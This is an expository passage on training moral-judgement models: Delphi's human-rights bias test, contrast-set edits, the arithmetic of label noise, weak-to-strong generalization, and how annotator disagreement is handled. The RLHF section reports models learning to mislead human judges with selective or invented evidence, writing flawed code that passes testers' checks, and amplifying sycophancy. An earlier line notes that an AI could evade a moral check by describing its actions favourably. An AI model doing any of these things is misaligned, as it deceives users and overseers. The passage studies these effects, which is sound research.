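Discover reports that Delphi also struggled with questions about unlawful acts, such as whether being in a hurry could excuse running a red light. The training objective helps explain such failures. Each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, so a mistake about a rare kind hardly affects the total training error. It hardly affects the measured accuracy either, because held-out examples from the same source have the same proportions. But people trying to provoke a bad answer choose these rare cases. Jiang and colleagues had counted more than four million queries to the public demo by the time of a later revision of their preprint.

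### The human-rights test

Jiang and colleagues also built a test for bias that takes its correct answers from the assumption that everyone should have certain rights, rather than from annotators' verdicts. They wrote 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, most of the form "… have the right to equal pay", and combined each with 213 terms for groups of people, such as "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea", to produce 8,094 statements. The terms cover 12 categories, including gender, religion, nationality and appearance. The researchers counted any answer that denied a group one of these rights as evidence of bias.

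Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The failure rate was 6.07% for terms describing socioeconomic status, such as "poor people" and "lower-class people", and was also high for people from regions in conflict. Delphi made no errors for terms describing gender or sexual orientation. It failed on some statements about wealthy, non-disabled and beautiful people, which the researchers attribute to how seldom people mention such traits except to criticise privilege.

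When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements. Most of the original failures may therefore have come from the ambiguity of "have the right" described earlier. The remaining failures, which involved groups such as homeless people and people from North Korea, are harder to explain this way. Jiang and colleagues attribute them to biases in the data.

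A low failure rate on this test is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. A model could get nearly everything right by agreeing with any claim that a group should have a right. The exceptions are negatively worded statements, such as the one about slavery. Prejudice may be more likely to appear in judgements of specific situations. For example, Delphi's public demo gave a bad answer to a query about "black people walking towards you at night", which mentions no right. Alizadeh and colleagues later used the statements from this test to evaluate models that label cases by internal coherence.

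### The objection from Talat and colleagues

The derivation above supports the central objection of Talat and colleagues, that Delphi can at best mimic the people whose judgements it was trained on. They add that a population's average judgement is a poor substitute for ethics even if the sample is good. Societies work out their norms through debate, and a norm accepted today may have begun as a minority's dissent. A model fitted to the average at the time would have predicted that the dissenters were wrong, and it could not have taken part in the debate that changed people's minds.

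Talat and colleagues also object that a short text leaves out too much. For example, "Stealing money if you are bored" omits who is stealing and from whom. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it. The wording can also be ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" may be about what the speaker wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question. Since Delphi doesn't produce clarifying questions, its answer is based on whichever reading its training makes most likely.

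In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to the view that moral disagreement makes the project futile. They accept that moral differences matter, but cite evidence from comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that people's moral systems also have important similarities, which a machine might learn. They also argue that learning from examples reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, because someone who programs in moral principles has to choose them.

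The first reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks there are no shared norms to learn, but it does not show that the Norm Bank's annotators are a good guide to those norms. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether a norm is near-universal or American. For example, Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. The second reply is true of moral principles, but researchers who collect examples still choose the sources, the wording and the categories.

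Another complaint is that the Norm Bank mixes morality with other things. Jiang and colleagues partly answer this by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, so they include both. This would justify labelling rudeness alongside cruelty, but it does less to justify the verdict on soy milk and allergies.

The 259 detailed situations show that Delphi can use relevant context if the text states it. The model still gives a verdict when the text omits that context.

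### What changed between 2021 and 2025

Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims about Delphi in their 2025 paper than in the 2021 text. Talat and colleagues quote the 2021 text as describing Delphi as "the first unified model of descriptive ethics" and its data as gathered "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". In 2025, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgements of participants in the United States, that the annotators were primarily educated and white, and that the system is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They also leave out a third mode, in which Delphi compared two actions, and add GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the models they test against it. Delphi's lead over the best model tested without examples shrank from about 33 points to 13.

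The paper includes two attempts to correct the annotators' biases. Both follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find people's underlying moral principles by studying their judgements of many cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements, a process he called reflective equilibrium.

The first attempt, Delphi+, adds more labels and was already running on the public demo at the time of the revised preprint. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers and correct it if necessary. Failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% in the "should" version. Because annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, they may have let some doubtful answers stand.

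The second attempt, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules. For a query such as "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole query, on paraphrases and on its parts. It then adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". A solver chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

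where *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the solver keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it. The second sum covers the pairs that conflict, and each pair adds a point unless the solver keeps both verdicts. Dropping a verdict therefore loses its weight *w* and gains one point for each conflict with a verdict that stays. Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, so dropping one pays off only if it conflicts with at least four verdicts that stay. A rule has a weight of 1 and needs only two such conflicts. The final answer is the majority among the verdicts that remain, which for the genocide query is negative.

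Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The lower accuracy on the Norm Bank may come from rules applied badly, or from rules that correctly overrode a bad label. The score cannot show which, because it measures agreement with the labels that the rules are supposed to correct.

### Small edits that change the right verdict

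A model can predict its annotators' judgements very well on familiar cases without having learned which details matter to them. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested this with contrast sets, which are test cases made by slightly editing existing ones. The model was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Delphi's, and was trained on Moral Stories, one of the Norm Bank's sources. Moral Stories consists of short stories written by crowdworkers, each with a social norm, an action that follows or breaks it, and a consequence.

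Fitzgerald edited stories from the first 333 rows of the dataset. Some edits left the right verdict as it was, and others reversed it:

| Edit | Does the right verdict change? | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Swap genders or names | No | 324 | 100% |
| Attach an irrelevant or misleading norm | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Add wording that praises or condemns the action | No | 328 | 71.7% |
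| Change a detail of the situation | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

In one edit of the last kind, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. The norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies, but the rest of the story is almost the same.

The 51.6% score suggests that the classifier changed its verdict for about half of the edited stories and kept its old verdict for the rest. It was almost always right about the original stories, so it would have scored close to zero if the edits had not affected its verdicts. It was therefore probably not guessing, although guessing between two verdicts would produce a similar score. It did worst when the edit replaced an object, as with the candy cigarettes, getting only 6 of 23 right.

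The fourth row of the table shows a different weakness. Adding a phrase such as "Sam behaves morally by" before a description of Sam shooting a man over a parking space could change the classifier's answer, even though the action was the same. If someone used such a model to check the conduct of another AI system, that system could pass the check by describing its actions favourably.

These figures are rough because Fitzgerald wrote the edits and decided the new verdicts without anyone else checking them, and some categories contain very few cases. The results also do not carry over directly to Delphi, which is larger, was trained on more varied data and did well on its own test of added details. However, Delphi's developers wrote that test themselves, and it measured shifts in judgement, whereas Fitzgerald looked for edits that reverse the verdict.

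Fitzgerald suggests retraining the classifier on more edited cases. If the training data includes both the real and the candy cigarettes, with opposite labels, a model can't label both correctly from the rest of the story alone. Hendrycks and colleagues built their pairs of nearly identical scenarios for the same reason. This method depends on someone thinking of the relevant edits in advance. Another approach is to have the model generate questions about missing details before it answers. Fitzgerald cites ClarifyDelphi, which other researchers trained to generate such questions.

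## What label errors do to a model trained on them

Two datasets with the same number of mistaken labels can produce very different models. In a large dataset, random errors mostly cancel out, and a model can still learn the right verdicts. If the errors recur for one kind of case, the model learns them too. In the calculations below, the right verdict is the one annotators would give on careful review under the labelling rule, so the arithmetic does not depend on whether moral questions have true answers.

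### Random errors

Let *q* be the probability that a careful annotator would label an act "wrong", and suppose that slips reverse a share *r* of all labels at random. A stored label of "wrong" is then either a careful "wrong" that survived, with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, or a careful "acceptable" that a slip reversed, with probability *r*(1 − *q*). Together they give the share of "wrong" labels in the data:

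$$\tilde q = (1-r)\,q + r\,(1-q) = r + (1-2r)\,q$$

With enough data, the probability the model gives for "wrong" approaches the share of "wrong" labels in the data, errors included, instead of *q*, the share careful annotators would give. If careful annotators would call an act wrong 90% of the time and slips reverse 20% of labels, the model's probability approaches 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The verdict survives because

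$$\tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(q - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as *r* is below one half, both sides have the same sign, and an act that careful annotators would mostly call wrong still comes out as wrong. But the margin shrinks, in this case from 0.40 to 0.24. A system that flags conduct only when its predicted probability of wrongness is at least 80% would flag this act after training on clean labels, but not after training on the noisy ones. The number of labels needed to tell which side of one half a case falls on grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so a 20% error rate multiplies that number by about 2.8.

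### Errors that lean in one direction

Suppose that people who write about reading a partner's messages tend to do so in long posts, and mention only near the end that the partner had refused permission. Hurried annotators miss this detail, and label as acceptable 40% of the cases that they would call wrong on a careful reading. No errors run the other way. If *a* is the share of wrong acts labelled acceptable and *b* the share of acceptable acts labelled wrong, the formula becomes

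$$\tilde q = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q)$$

With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0 and *q* = 0.7, the result is 0.42, so the model judges the act acceptable. It judges an act wrong only if *q* is above 0.83. If *a* were above one half, the model would accept even acts that every careful reader condemns. The gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found between questions about features and questions about violations tends towards too many violations, so it would appear in the formula as a higher *b*.

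More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 25 labels on such cases, there is about a one in five chance that the majority label is "wrong", so a small dataset might give the right verdict by luck. With 1,000 labels, the chance is below one in a million.

The overall error rate is a poor guide to this problem. If cases like this make up 5% of a dataset and all other labels are right, less than 3% of the labels are mistaken, yet the model gets the whole category wrong. A dataset with 20% random errors has a much higher error rate but still teaches the right verdicts. Testing on held-out labels from the same source doesn't reveal the problem either. Since 58% of the labels for these cases are "acceptable", a model that gives the mistaken verdict scores 58% on them, while one that gives the careful verdict scores 42%.

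### What extra annotators buy

Paying several people to label each case and storing the majority label works well against independent errors. If each of five annotators errs in 20% of cases, the majority is mistaken only when at least three err together:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 5.8\%$$

If all five annotators make the same error because they read the same misleading text, the error rate stays at 20%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which something misleads every annotator 10% of the time and each errs independently in a ninth of the remaining cases, so each annotator's error rate is still 20%.

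| Annotators per case | All errors independent | About half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle column, going from five annotators to fifteen triples the cost and removes one percentage point of error.

How strongly people's errors correlate depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. When the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. At the forecasters' correlations, five people would be equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.6 independent judges. The correlation for moral labels could be higher, because annotators recruited from one forum or one country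 have more in common than forecasters do, or lower, because moral cases may contain fewer details that lead many people to the same error.

Language models are a cheap substitute for human annotators, but their errors overlap much more than human errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. An audit found that mistakes in the answer key, which can make models appear to err together, were not the main cause of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so choosing the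 most accurate models as annotators reduces the benefit of using several.

Comparing annotators cannot reveal an error that all of them share. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a short proof for numerical labels. Adding any amount to the true value and subtracting the same amount from every annotator's error leaves all the labels unchanged. The same obstacle arises in Chew and colleagues' formula.

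### Memorising mistaken labels

The formulas above assume that the model is trained on many labels for each kind of case and learns their average. But when a description occurs only once, a large network can memorise its label even if the label is a slip, and this can change its verdicts on similar cases too. If a slip recurs in several of the Norm Bank's automatic rewordings, the model can even learn it as a pattern.

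Networks usually take longer to learn random labelling errors than general patterns, because a pattern found in thousands of examples repeatedly pushes the parameters in the same direction, while a random error affects them only when its own example comes up. A developer may therefore be able to stop training after the model has learned the patterns but before it has fitted the random errors. Systematic errors are harder to avoid this way because they are patterns themselves.

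### A strong model trained by a weaker one

OpenAI researchers carried out the best-known experiments on what a capable model does with mistaken labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They trained a small model on half of a dataset with its true labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels. They then measured how much of the gap the weakly supervised student closed:

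$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student scores 0 if it copies its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels.

All the models were pretrained and came from the GPT-4 family, and the students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging for moral labels, because reward models are one of the main ways human judgements shape an assistant.

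The 22 tasks included four of the five parts of ETHICS: justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their plots for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how well the method worked on any of the four. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. It found gains on 21 datasets, but three of the ETHICS datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. It is surprising that such a small model scored so high on a test of moral judgement, and this may mean that the data contained a simple cue to the labels. Neither study therefore gives good evidence of how far a strong model corrects mistaken moral labels.

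On other tasks, the students corrected some of their supervisors' errors and copied others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) ran the same kind of experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' own 79.2%. Training on true labels raised it to 86.3%, so on these averages the students trained on supervisors' labels closed about 46% of the gap between 79.2% and 86.3%. When the supervisor got a test case wrong and a student trained on true labels got it right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was also right 71.9% of the time. Students improved less on tasks where they and their supervisors tended to make the same mistakes.

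Burns and colleagues also concluded that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

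Burns and colleagues tested which errors a student copies by creating sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. The student's accuracy often improved throughout training when they had flipped labels at random, but it picked up the mistakes much faster when they had flipped the labels of the longest texts. In the most extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The accuracy of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to the model it will produce, which is why a test of ICM labels described later compares them with random errors at equal accuracy.

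Li and Cai give a mathematical account of this for a simplified student, one that learns by projecting the labels onto the functions it can represent. Let *f* be the true judgement, expressed as a number for each case, and *e* the supervisor's error. *P* keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, and *Q* keeps the rest. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2$$

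The student reproduces all of *Pe*, the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent, and none of *Qe*, the part that it cannot. It also misses *Qf*, the part of the truth that it cannot represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error depends only on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. It is 6 if the student can and 3 if it cannot.

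Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so these equations do not apply to it exactly, but they still suggest that a model could learn the errors in human moral labels. A language model pretrained on human writing has seen a great deal of careless and partisan moral reasoning, and can probably represent a tendency such as siding with whoever tells the story. Burns and colleagues similarly expect future models to understand human behaviour much better than the student models in their experiment understood a small model's mistakes, which would make human errors easier to imitate.

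Later work has mostly confirmed that systematic errors persist. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its statistical framework, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student often does worse than its supervisors when the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. A model that gives moral advice to the public regularly faces cases unlike those it was trained on, as Delphi did.

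### Correcting, cleaning and stopping early

If someone knows how often each kind of label is mistaken, they can undo the effect. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) arranges the error rates in a table called the noise transition matrix, and uses it to adjust the training loss. For two verdicts, this amounts to solving the earlier formula for *q*:

$$q = \frac{\tilde q - b}{1 - a - b}$$

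The correction turns the 0.74 in the first example back into 0.9, and the 0.42 in the second back into 0.7. It assumes that the error rates are known and that they depend only on the correct verdict. The second assumption fails for the posts about a partner's messages. If half the cases in the dataset are wrong acts, only 2.8% of all the wrong acts are mislabelled. A developer who corrects with this average rate raises the 0.42 only to 0.43, and the model still calls the act acceptable.

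The error rates are also hard to estimate. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one common method estimates them from the predictions of a network trained without correction. That network will have learned the systematic errors too, so its predictions will repeat them. Training on one half of the data and checking against the other half doesn't help, because a random split gives both halves the same error rates.

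Instead of adjusting the loss, developers can clean the data by removing or relabelling suspicious cases. They usually suspect a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. This catches isolated slips, but it also catches rare and difficult cases, as happened when Hendrycks and colleagues selected their Hard Test set by model error. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) reports that methods which give suspicious cases less weight often lose useful examples, while relabelling can spread the model's own errors. Cleaning can also make systematic errors worse. If 58% of the labels on a kind of act are wrongly "acceptable", a model trained on them will flag the correct 42%.

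EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the larger model's internal activations and used them to try to reduce the errors in its weak labels. One version dropped the roughly 10% of cases on which a classifier disagreed most with the label, and another replaced all the labels with a classifier's predictions. Both did worse than training on the original labels.

A milder approach mixes each label with the model's current prediction. Burns and colleagues gave the student's prediction a weight of up to 0.75 in the training target, which lets the student's answers differ from its supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI's smaller models did better with this method on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method relies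 on the student's prediction being better than the label where the two conflict. That is plausible for science questions, but on moral questions the method gives more influence to whatever the model absorbed in pretraining.

Early stopping relies on the model learning the right patterns before the mistakes, and on someone being able to tell when to stop. Burns and colleagues measured how much the timing of the stop matters on the language tasks. Stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked gave only about a third of that improvement. They call using true labels cheating, because a developer who had enough true labels would train on them.

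A small set of trustworthy labels would still help with all these methods. Li and Cai prove, for their simplified student, that unlabelled data cannot always show which supervisor to trust, but that a modest number of clean labels can be enough to choose between a few supervisors. Where the errors are slips and misreadings, annotators can produce such labels by reviewing a sample of their own verdicts, as *VariErr NLI* proposed. This review is much less likely to reveal an assumption that all the annotators share.

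### When an assistant optimises against the errors

A classifier trained on biased labels reproduces the bias, and an assistant trained to maximise a score learned from such labels can enlarge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score replies so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and the assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring replies. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of reply, the assistant learns to produce it more often.

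Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for replies that endorse a user's false belief. In the idealised version of RLHF, the assistant's probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x* is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π<sub>base</sub> is the model before this training, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a user who is in the wrong describes a quarrel with a colleague, and annotators have a 60% chance of preferring any reply that takes the user's side to any reply that doesn't. The standard reward model represents this as a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of taking the user's side by 1.5. If the model originally took the user's side half the time, it does so 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the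 annotators' preference. This rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

Optimisation can also make rare faults common. In best-of-*N* sampling, the system generates *N* replies and returns the one with the highest reward. If 2% of replies contain a fault and the reward model always scores those replies highest, the fault appears in 18% of the returned replies when *N* is 10 and in 87% when *N* is 100. Such a fault would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data.

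In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that RLHF can teach models to mislead people as well as reward models. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, because the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, and the models learned to write flawed programs that passed the tests people tended to try. Wen and colleagues could detect this only because both tasks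 have correct answers on record. Moral advice has no such record, so rising approval could be mistaken for progress.

The models in that study are now old, but Shapira and colleagues found the conditions for the same effect in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed received a higher average reward. Best-of-*N* sampling increased agreement with the user's mistake on those prompts as *N* grew, and reduced it on the others. The same training can therefore worsen a bias on some questions while correcting mistakes on others, depending on which reply the reward model scores higher.

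The bias may come from who labels the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. Using separate annotators would weaken this effect, except for mistaken beliefs that most annotators hold.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It penalizes replies that agree with the user, but only on prompts where the user is mistaken. An answer key can identify those prompts for trivia questions, but for the quarrel with a colleague, the developer would first need a reliable judgement of who was in the wrong.

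## What happens to disagreement among annotators

Careful review can remove mistakes from a set of labels, but people who have read the same description and thought about it will still disagree about some cases. Most datasets store only one verdict for each of these cases. That verdict depends partly on chance, and a model trained on it cannot learn that people disagreed.

### A divided case in the pipeline

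Suppose that 60% of a population think it is wrong to quit a job without notice, 40% think it is acceptable, and nobody makes a slip. A dataset maker asks five people chosen at random and stores the verdict that most of them give:

| Votes for "wrong" | Probability | Majority label | Passes a four-of-five filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | Wrong | Yes |
| 4 | 25.9% | Wrong | Yes |
| 3 | 34.6% | Wrong | No |
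| 2 | 23.0% | Acceptable | No |
| 1 | 7.7% | Acceptable | Yes |
| 0 | 1.0% | Acceptable | Yes |

The panel returns the minority verdict about 32% of the time, the sum of the last three rows. A panel of 15 would still do so 21% of the time.

A filter that requires at least four of five annotators to agree, like the one for ETHICS, keeps a case that splits the population 60 to 40 about 42% of the time. About a fifth of the cases it keeps are labelled with the minority verdict, because at least four of the five annotators happened to come from the 40%. In every case it keeps, the annotators appear to agree much more than the population does.

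A classifier trained to output the majority label then outputs "wrong" or "acceptable" without showing that annotators were divided. Its internal probability is a poor substitute because it depends on the size of the panel as well as on what people think. If the training data contains many cases like this one, the probability of "wrong" approaches 68% with panels of five, 79% after the filter, and 98% with panels of 101.

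Majority labels can also contradict one another when every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe two similar sentences that contain the same phrase but get opposite labels, because they go to different panels and most of one panel finds the phrase offensive while most of the other doesn't. If annotators as a whole split 60/40 in the same direction on two near-identical sentences, and each sentence goes to a random panel of five, the majority labels will differ 43% of the time.

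*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives on subjective tasks and typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. The extent of this depends on who the annotators are and how their opinions divide. Suppose 40% of annotators disagree with the majority label. If they are spread evenly across social groups, majority voting overrules many individuals but no particular group, whereas if most of them are at-will employees, it repeatedly overrules that group.

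### Removing contested cases

Some researchers go further than the ETHICS filter and remove from existing datasets labels that look unreliable. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested two ways of choosing which labels to remove. Their classifiers identify the moral concern a text expresses, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, rather than judge whether an act is wrong. The categories come from moral foundations theory, which explains moral values through five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

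The first measure is the entropy of the labels on a text, the quantity *H* from the derivation of the training objective. It is zero when everyone chooses the same label. A three-to-two split gives 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels. An entropy filter removes the texts with the highest values, together with all their labels.

The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to a single annotator's label. A language model represents each text as a point, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. If *a* is the average distance from a text to the other texts with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to the texts with the nearest other label, then

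$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A negative value means that the text is more similar to texts with another label than to texts with its own. The filter removes the labels with the lowest values but can keep other annotators' labels on the same text.

Mokhberian and colleagues tested each filter on collections of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments, comparing it with removing the same amount of data at random. Removing labels with low silhouettes improved classification on all three. Removing texts with high entropy helped on the tweets, made only a small difference on the Reddit comments and did not help on the news articles. In the news dataset, each annotator looked for one assigned foundation, so many passages had a label from only one person and therefore had zero entropy even if that label was wrong.

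These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which also made the test easier. Suppose a fifth of a dataset consists of cases that divide the population 60/40, and each case is labelled by the majority vote of a panel of five. A model that always predicts the population's majority verdict will match the label on 68% of these divided cases. If it is right on 95% of the other cases, it scores about 90% overall. Removing the divided cases raises its score to 95% without any change to the model. Comparing the results with random removal doesn't solve this, because it leaves the test about as hard as before.

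Neither filter distinguishes errors from opinions. One tweet in the study, "no justice, no peace", received the labels "degradation" and "non-moral", which the researchers consider unrelated to the text. Another tweet welcomed the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, and its labels depended on whether annotators supported the police. The labels for both tweets have high entropy, so a strict enough entropy filter removes both the probable mistake and the political disagreement. It keeps any error that all the annotators share, because unanimous labels have zero entropy.

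The silhouette filter is riskier for small minorities. If a few annotators hold an unusual view about one kind of case, most similar texts will carry the other label, so these annotators' labels will look like mistakes. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their filters could remove the labels of particular groups. They suggest removing data separately within each demographic group, or giving priority to labels from minorities. Both approaches require knowing who the annotators were, and neither would protect a minority defined by its moral outlook.

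### Soft labels

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who gave each verdict. Datasets such as Scruples record these shares. With enough data, the model's output for the quitting case approaches 60% "wrong". The share in a single panel of five typically differs from the population's by about 22 percentage points, so the model has to average over many similar cases.

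Soft labels count every vote as an opinion, so slips can make a settled question look divided. If slips reverse 10% of labels, the quitting case changes only from 60% to 58%, but an act that everyone condemns drops from 100% to 90%. The real rate of slips may be higher. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose this means that annotators who answer the same two-option question twice give different answers a quarter of the time, and that slips cause all the differences. Then about 15% of answers are slips, and an act that everyone condemns would appear to have about 15% dissent.

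A prediction of 50% is also ambiguous. It may mean that half the population would condemn the act, or that nearly everyone would agree but the model can't predict which verdict they would choose. Lourie and colleagues separate the two by having the model output a positive number for each verdict, α<sub>wrong</sub> and α<sub>acceptable</sub>. These define a distribution over the share of people who would call the act wrong. The predicted share is α<sub>wrong</sub>/(α<sub>wrong</sub> + α<sub>acceptable</sub>), and a larger sum concentrates the distribution around it. The pairs (60, 40) and (0.6, 0.4) both predict 60%, but the first puts most of its weight within about 10 points of that, while the second puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of votes for each verdict.

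Disagreement also limits how well any model can score. When annotators split 60/40 on a case, even a perfect model can predict a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only 60% of the time. Lourie and colleagues developed a way to estimate, from the vote counts alone, the score of an ideal model that predicts the true split for every case. In simulations, the estimates were within about 3% of the correct score. This helps researchers tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or from disagreement among annotators.

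A soft label doesn't show who disagreed. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a decision-maker usually needs to know who dissents and why. The other methods below, apart from preference learning, try to use the annotators' identities.

### Inferring one truth from many annotators

The oldest of these methods uses identities to remove disagreement. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), it has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since. It assumes that each case *i* has one true label *z*, and that each annotator *j* has a fixed table of error rates *a*<sub>j</sub>, called a confusion matrix. It then looks for the error rates that make the observed labels *y* most probable:

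$$\max_{\{a_j\}} \sum_i \log \sum_{z} p(z) \prod_j p(y_{ij} \mid z, a_j)$$

The product assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the standard algorithm, which alternates between two steps. One step estimates the probability that each label is correct, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. The other uses those probabilities to recalculate each annotator's error rates. The algorithm can start from the majority labels, and it repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

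For example, suppose five annotators label 200 acts. They all call 50 of them wrong and 50 acceptable. The other 100 are acts like quitting without notice, which the same three annotators always call wrong and the other two always call acceptable. The algorithm starts from the majority labels, so it treats 150 acts as wrong. It then estimates that the three never err and that the other two miss 100 of the 150 wrong acts. With these error rates, the next step gives every majority label a probability of 1, so the estimates stop changing.

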